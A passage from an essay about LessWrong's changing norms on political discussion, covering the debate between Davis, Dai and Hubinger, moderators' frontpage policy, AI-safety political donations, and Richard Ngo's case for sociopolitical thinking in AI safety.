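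A commenter, apparently Scott Alexander, was happy with the calculator with the extra rule, which works out every answer correctly but shows an error message instead of 13. People who only want cosines will never notice, because a cosine is never 13. The commenter thought that taboo political questions were similarly remote from questions about AI, and that if one became really important, members could consult widely and accept the damage for that issue alone.

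Davis replied that people often use a calculator several times in one problem. Suppose someone computes (6 + 7) + 1 in steps. They enter 6 + 7, get an error, and have nothing to add the 1 to. If they compute 6 + (7 + 1) instead, they get 8 and then 14. Addition is supposed to be associative, meaning that the grouping makes no difference, but on this calculator it determines whether they get an answer. They can avoid the error by regrouping, but to do that reliably they need to know where 13 will come up.

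The machine could do the whole sum internally, since 14 is allowed. A forum is more like the person working in steps, because members build on each other's posts. The commenter said academics who dodge taboo subjects in public "get everything 100% right" in private. Davis answered that this helps only the people they talk to in private.

Another commenter pointed out that the extra rule works only because the manufacturer already understands addition. Someone still trying to work out what addition is by generalising from known sums could go badly wrong if they believed that 6 + 7 = 15. The commenter argued that people are similarly confused about human preferences, minds and politics, and that some of the evidence they need is taboo. Designers of an AI meant to satisfy human preferences would need to understand those preferences.

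This is a better objection than the one about intermediate steps, but it treats a missing answer and a false one as the same. A student who knows that 6 + 6 is 12 and 6 + 8 is 14 can probably guess 6 + 7, but one who has learned that 6 + 7 is 15 will look for a rule that fits. LessWrong's norm was to leave political questions alone, which is more like an error message than a wrong answer, provided that members discourage both sides equally. One commenter had learned a stricter rule from another member, Jim Babcock: if people get punished for saying something, it is generally unethical to argue for the opposite, even if you believe it, because the other side can't answer.

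Davis also argued that Yudkowsky and Bostrom would not have noticed the alignment problem, which serious academics then thought was science fiction, if they had been protecting the reputation of an existing research agenda. A commenter replied that claims about the future of AI were always obviously important if true, so members could defend unpopular ideas of that kind and leave the others alone. Hubinger said he had never recommended protecting an agenda at all costs. He wanted people to think hard about what matters most and to keep only hot-button issues offline. He declined to continue the discussion because he didn't think such conversations worked online.

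By the end, Davis and Dai were closer to agreement than the title of Davis's post suggests. Dai asked whether Davis wanted members to discuss politics on LessWrong without giving any weight to taint, which Dai thought could make AI safety "politically radioactive". Davis said no. He was happy to send political arguments to a separate forum, with pseudonyms if necessary, and wanted curious people to defend each other when they got into trouble. But he found Hubinger's demand that they take the arguments offline onerous.

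One commenter noted that people were debating this in metaphors, even though almost everyone knew what the metaphors stood for. The commenter couldn't see how this would lead to a meaningful conclusion, but also worried about selective screenshots on Twitter. Whether the taboo questions are more like cosines or more like a sum with 13 in the middle depends on the questions, and few people in the thread had named any.

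## Whether AI risk can be kept apart from politics, and what LessWrong did after 2019

In the comments under *Against Premature Abstraction of Political Issues*, Dai told Hubinger that "x-risk is inherently political" and would inevitably conflict with other people's politics as the movement grew. The post's argument doesn't depend on this claim.

In his reply, Dai predicted the conflict and expected people who didn't understand politics to handle it badly. He thought members should gain that understanding partly by discussing politics in public on LessWrong. Only this last claim is a direct reason to relax the norm, since someone could accept the other two and suggest that members learn about politics another way, such as by working for a senator.

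Dai thought the conflict had already started and linked to an example. In response, Hubinger agreed with Weyl, apparently the economist Glen Weyl, that talking "loudly and publicly" about racism and sexism was very effective, at least when a subject involved them. So even Hubinger, who wanted no politics on LessWrong, thought researchers might need to take some political positions in public.

### Two disputes over AI policy

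On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, withdraw its two most advanced models. Both were available again on 1 July.

This shows that a government will use its power over advanced AI, but Dai had specifically predicted a conflict between people worried about existential risk and people with other values. Here the government restricted the models, which is roughly what many people worried about existential risk want governments to be able to do. One LessWrong commenter thought Trump had begun restricting AI because Anthropic's Mythos model scared him, and complained that the restrictions mostly applied to releasing models outside the company.

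A dispute about Anthropic's motives fits the prediction better. In October 2025, David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, publicly accused the company of pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves, for example by shutting out smaller rivals. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training.

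Sacks was in effect accusing Anthropic of a hidden agenda, and he may be wrong. To find out, someone would have to work out what each particular rule would cost Anthropic and its competitors, because Amodei's general reasons for slowing down are not enough to tell.

The prediction has therefore come true for AI policy. "Inherently" political is a stronger claim, and it fits policy proposals better than technical research. Any rule about who may train a model restricts somebody who would rather be free of it, so proposals to slow AI down are political in any country. When a commenter compared AI alignment in 2039 with astronomy in 1632, someone asked whether the commenter expected technical alignment work to be a political issue by then. Neither of the disputes described above was about whether some method of making models safe works. Hubinger could accept Dai's prediction and still want a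 forum where researchers discuss only the methods.

### Timeless or non-political

After the January 2020 notice about the US election, LessWrong's moderators kept political posts on personal blogs, but they came to disagree about why. This surfaced when a member posted a question about "wokism". One moderator put the question on the frontpage, and Raemon moved it back to the member's personal blog. Raemon explained that under the site's published guidance "highly divisive topics" belonged on personal blogs, and that the site still told authors in a tooltip to avoid politics.

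However, Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, and another moderator, Ruby, now thought that frontpage posts should be timeless, whether or not they were political. Habryka apparently said he had always intended this, and that the wording about politics came from "a bit of a weird game-of-telephone". If so, the moderators had misremembered their own rule, much as members misremembered Yudkowsky's essay.

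An author would revise a post differently under each rule. To make it timeless, they would explain why the question will still matter in ten years, when the media have moved on. To make it less political, they would try to draw readers' attention away from the current conflict. Raemon, who was in the minority on the team, saw something "good/pure" in the timeless rule but thought the rule against politics was too important to give up. The choice of rule made no difference to this post, because Habryka didn't think it was timeless either.

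It also affects Dai's argument less than one might expect. A particular remark or bill rarely interests anyone ten years later, so both rules favour the general version of a dispute. Raemon did have one new piece of evidence for caution, which was that many commenters seemed unaware of their own political assumptions. Raemon thought this was the predictable result of newcomers finding the post on the frontpage. That is a moderator's impression of one thread, but earlier warnings about newcomers had mostly been guesses.

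Habryka described the policy again in a later thread, after readers objected to his comments about the US government. One reader asked people not to imply that LessWrong's readers would naturally prefer one American party. Another thought that nobody should be able to tell from Habryka's comments which party he preferred, since he ran the site. A third replied that Yudkowsky doesn't ask for this in his essay. Habryka didn't want this defence to mislead anyone about the site's history, so he said that LessWrong had discouraged discussion of US politics for many years under his management. It had stopped doing so "around 4-5 years ago", as politics became more relevant to many members' goals. The frontpage still excluded posts about US politics unless the author tried hard to be timeless and non-partisan.

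Habryka was writing nearly two decades after Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, so the change probably came between about 2020 and 2022. His reason for the change is close to Dai's prediction. The reader who wanted him to hide his preferences feared a feedback loop in which a few conservatives leave, the remaining members criticise conservatives more freely, and more conservatives leave until zealots dominate the site. Habryka shared the worry but thought people should state their views openly and try hard to be fair. Dai's argument about hidden agendas supports Habryka, since moderators who hide their preferences still have them.

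### Donations, allies and the president

Some of the new political discussion was practical. In October 2025, Eric Neyman recommended donating to Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written the RAISE Act, an AI safety bill, and was running for Congress. Two days later he recommended Scott Wiener, who had written two such bills in California. Neyman estimated that giving to Wiener was about 75% as good as giving to Bores had been, mainly because Wiener wanted Nancy Pelosi's seat and she hadn't yet said whether she would retire. A reader asked whether donors could attach a note saying they cared about AI safety, so that Wiener would spend more time on it if he won.

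Neyman gave $7,000, the legal maximum, but warned readers who might want to work in government to think about their careers first, because backing a challenger to a powerful incumbent could count against them. This warning applies Hubinger's worry about association to individual donors.

Members upvoted posts like these. By late May 2026, Neyman's update on the Bores campaign had 226 points, and a post in which Yudkowsky argued that only law can prevent extinction had 700, the second-highest score of any post that year. In 2019, Dai had seen a post about social justice fall to −5. The recent posts were about AI, so the comparison isn't quite fair, but it suggests that voters no longer downvoted a post just for being political.

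A 2025 thread about speakers from Trump's MAGA movement at NatCon, a conference for national conservatives, went less smoothly. Members argued about whether one conservative critic of the AI companies was too abusive on Twitter to make a good ally. Habryka quoted several of the man's insults and said he had also called for violence. Another member searched for such calls and mostly found the man speaking against violence, but this did not persuade Habryka. One of Habryka's critics then estimated that Habryka had broken seven or eight of another website's commenting guidelines in an older discussion about honey.

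The same critic warned that conservatives were probably reading the thread to decide whether they wanted to ally with the people in it. Dai had hoped LessWrong would be a place to practise politics, but members who discuss possible allies in public are already engaging in real politics with them. Another commenter thought the word "conservatives" was too broad to be useful, and that the faction at NatCon was flashy but had too little influence to set Republican technology policy. This commenter suggested discussing opponents of technology as a group, including environmentalists and artists on the left.

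In January 2026 Raemon posted a question, *What's a good methodology for "is Trump unusual about executive overreach..."*. Raemon and another member, Elizabeth, wanted about 250 AI agents to search American history year by year for incidents such as a president ignoring a court order. They first asked what evidence would change the minds of people who disagreed with them.

Readers found problems with the plan. One compared it to counting the presidents who lied under oath and concluding that Bill Clinton was the most corrupt. Such a count would miss the Teapot Dome scandal, in which a cabinet member took bribes to lease the nation's oil secretly and cheaply. Another reader had seen some people use "usual" to mean the era of Clinton, Bush and Obama, and others use it to mean what came before. A third argued that Trump's supporters regard the press as part of the corrupt system he is fighting,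 so relying on news coverage for any tally would mean assuming what they dispute. Raemon partly agreed, but thought both sides would at least accept that a conflict with a court had happened. Raemon then added measures that Trump's supporters might care about, such as how many nationwide injunctions federal courts had issued.

As Dai's first premise describes, readers checked a general term against the case and found things it left out. They could do this because Raemon had named the president.

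One member objected to politics appearing in a "marvelously politics-free space". Raemon replied that the space was not politics-free, since members had discussed Covid, the first Trump administration, and whether people in Eastern Europe should evacuate because of the situation in Ukraine. The member later called the complaint an overreaction to a carefully composed post, but still feared an outbreak of political quarrels. Raemon also took that risk seriously, and said that moderators applied stricter standards to new users who arrived to talk about politics. Dai had suggested a similar safeguard in 2019.

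Other readers wondered why several recent posts took it for granted that Trump was a danger. For example, *Strong bipartisan leadership for resistance to Trump* went straight to who should lead the resistance, and expressed hope for a leader close to the Democrats with a Republican second-in-command. Raemon explained that members had been discussing the subject in person and on private Slack channels, because they mostly didn't discuss it on LessWrong. When they finally posted, they left out assumptions they had stopped noticing.

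Raemon added that these private circles had "more extreme filter bubbles than LW". This is the best evidence so far against Hubinger's proposal to take politics offline, and it supports Dai's claim about public discussion. It is one person's report, but Raemon had seen both private and public conversations.

It is harder to show that members learned much about politics. *The Only Option Left* complained that from 2020 to 2024 LessWrong and a related forum published little policy forecasting that anyone could score afterwards. Members had taken Yudkowsky's warning to mean "smart people don't touch politics", and when the subject came up they usually asked whether they were allowed to discuss it. Raemon intended to make predictions before running the search, which would be a start. Neyman's 75% is harder to score, because nobody will observe how much good each donation did.

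### Ngo's case for sociopolitical thinking

Richard Ngo, who had worked on alignment and governance at DeepMind and OpenAI, argued in *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025) that the field had outgrown its earlier habits. It had first developed ideas, then built organisations, and now it affected national policy. A startup that fails goes bankrupt, but a movement that shapes AI regulation badly can do enormous harm, so Ngo argued that the field needed people who study the large forces behind political events.

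Ngo described two camps within AI safety. One fears anarchy, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and wants central control. He thought this view appealed most to Democrats. The other fears that a few officials or companies will use AI to control everyone else, and wants power spread widely. He associated this view with Republicans and Elon Musk. He worried that the camps would become as polarised as the parties, and wanted checks and balances that both camps could trust.

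Dai had expected conflict with outsiders, and Ngo's account suggests that conflict could also divide the field. But the political parties don't fit the camps neatly. A Republican administration, for example, forced Anthropic to withdraw its models in 2026.

Ngo said that environmentalists had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, as an example of how well-meaning movements do harm. A commenter replied that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing it. Even if Ngo is right about nuclear power, the example only weakly supports Dai's claim about political naivety, because environmentalists had plenty of political experience and won many of the fights that Ngo regrets.

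A better example is the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman in November 2023. Altman was back within days, and the board had given the public almost no justification. Ngo said that this, more than anything else, shook him out of complacency and started him thinking about politics. One commenter defended the board, arguing that Altman would otherwise have gained full control and that its mistake was to act too early. On either view, people worried about AI safety lost a power struggle, and better political judgement might have helped them.

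Critics who agree that the field is naive disagree about how to fix that. In an earlier essay, *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, Ngo warned that people who try to gain control may provoke a backlash, become more worried and then seek even more control. He wanted them to make contributions that would help if the wider world cooperated. *Pragmatisation the way forward*, a reply to one of his later posts, also described technical safety as "politically-naive", but recommended working with money and power instead of trying to reform the community's norms.

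Ngo's readers corrected several of his facts. He had shown a graph in which the US economy grew by 55% from 2000 to 2022 and the EU's by 35%, and blamed regulation for Europe's slower growth. A reader on another forum pointed out that the US population had grown by about 20% and the EU's by 5%. With the same growth per person but the EU's population growth, the US economy would have grown by about 36% (1.55 / 1.20 × 1.05 ≈ 1.36), almost the same as the EU's.

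Ngo had also said that Musk wanted his company xAI to build a "maximally truth-seeking AI" and decentralise control over information. A LessWrong reader objected, citing news reports that xAI's chatbot Grok had censored criticism of Musk. Ngo didn't think the reports proved that Musk was responsible. Habryka agreed that the case was ambiguous, but offered an even bet that within a year Musk would clearly enact and endorse censorship of criticism of himself or the Trump administration. Ngo then conceded that he should have separated a group's platform from its motives. He suggested that the motive might be more accurately described as favouring decentralisation until you can centralise power yourself, though he thought this was probably a bit too cynical about Musk.

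Ngo treated a general principle as a sufficient account of what someone wants, which was the mistake Dai had warned about. Readers caught it by arguing about a particular company, on a post that LessWrong had put on its frontpage.

### Dai's later views

In the spring of 2025 Ngo and Dai argued about what makes the world better. Dai emphasised careful philosophical reasoning. Ngo thought political activism mattered about as much for moral progress, because it maintains societies in which such progress can happen. He also argued that the US government couldn't respond well to AI risk unless it functioned well in general, which depends on politics. Ngo's arguments sounded closer to Dai's 2019 position than Dai's own arguments did by then.

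Dai had not entirely reversed his position. He blamed careless reasoning for several political disasters, including Sun Yat-sen's attempt to turn China from a monarchy into a democratic republic almost overnight. In his account, reformers who thought of rights as natural underestimated the institutions and habits needed to secure them, and the collapse that followed helped the Communists take power. This was his old worry about political naivety on a much larger scale, but he now looked to philosophy for the remedy. He was reluctant to spread his ideas to people who might apply them overconfidently, but he was practising on X, formerly Twitter, in case spreading them became worthwhile.

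Ngo mentioned some right-wing philosophers who he thought were grappling with important aspects of moral progress. Although the site had by then stopped discouraging politics, he didn't name them, because they were "too controversial for LessWrong" and would take over the thread. He planned to write about them later. Until he did, Dai could not judge whether they supported the point.

More recently, Dai has criticised early AI safety researchers for not emphasising that they might be unable to solve alignment in time without a long pause in AI development. He fears that people who build careers and reputations on proposed solutions will make it harder to agree on a pause later. One reader answered that even a consensus wouldn't produce a long enough pause. The two disagree about what governments can be persuaded to do, which more philosophy won't settle.

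### The cost of political association

Hubinger feared that politics would damage the field's reputation, and some contributors think it has. One argued that people working on AI governance had "throw[n] in with the Democrats" and alienated Trump's supporters. A commenter on Ngo's talk thought that people in governance had already caused some of the polarisation by campaigning before the public cared about AI. Someone else advised Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, to focus on technical policy that few people understand and not to "contaminate your message with partisanship".

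These are opinions about what would have happened otherwise, and others dispute them. One respondent pointed to bills with support from both parties and said that AI safety was in a reasonably good position. He or she expected the issue to become partisan by 2028 whatever the community did, because it would matter more to voters and American politics would divide them over it, and recommended keeping AI out of the headlines for as long as possible while quietly passing bills. By contrast, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published after a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated, argued that the field had warned people about AI before building a broad coalition that could turn their fear and anger into political action.

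None of this shows that object-level discussion on LessWrong reduced support for the field. The complaints are mostly about alliances and campaigns, which people could have pursued just as easily without any such discussion on the forum. LessWrong's managers have also accepted some reputational risk for the sake of AI safety. In 2025 they redesigned the frontpage to advertise a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of advanced AI. One reader thought this would discourage sceptics from joining, and another said it undermined the site's value as neutral ground. Habryka said he would do something similar for an equally well-written book he disagreed with. Raemon conceded that the advertisement used up some goodwill, but thought the subject was important enough to justify it.
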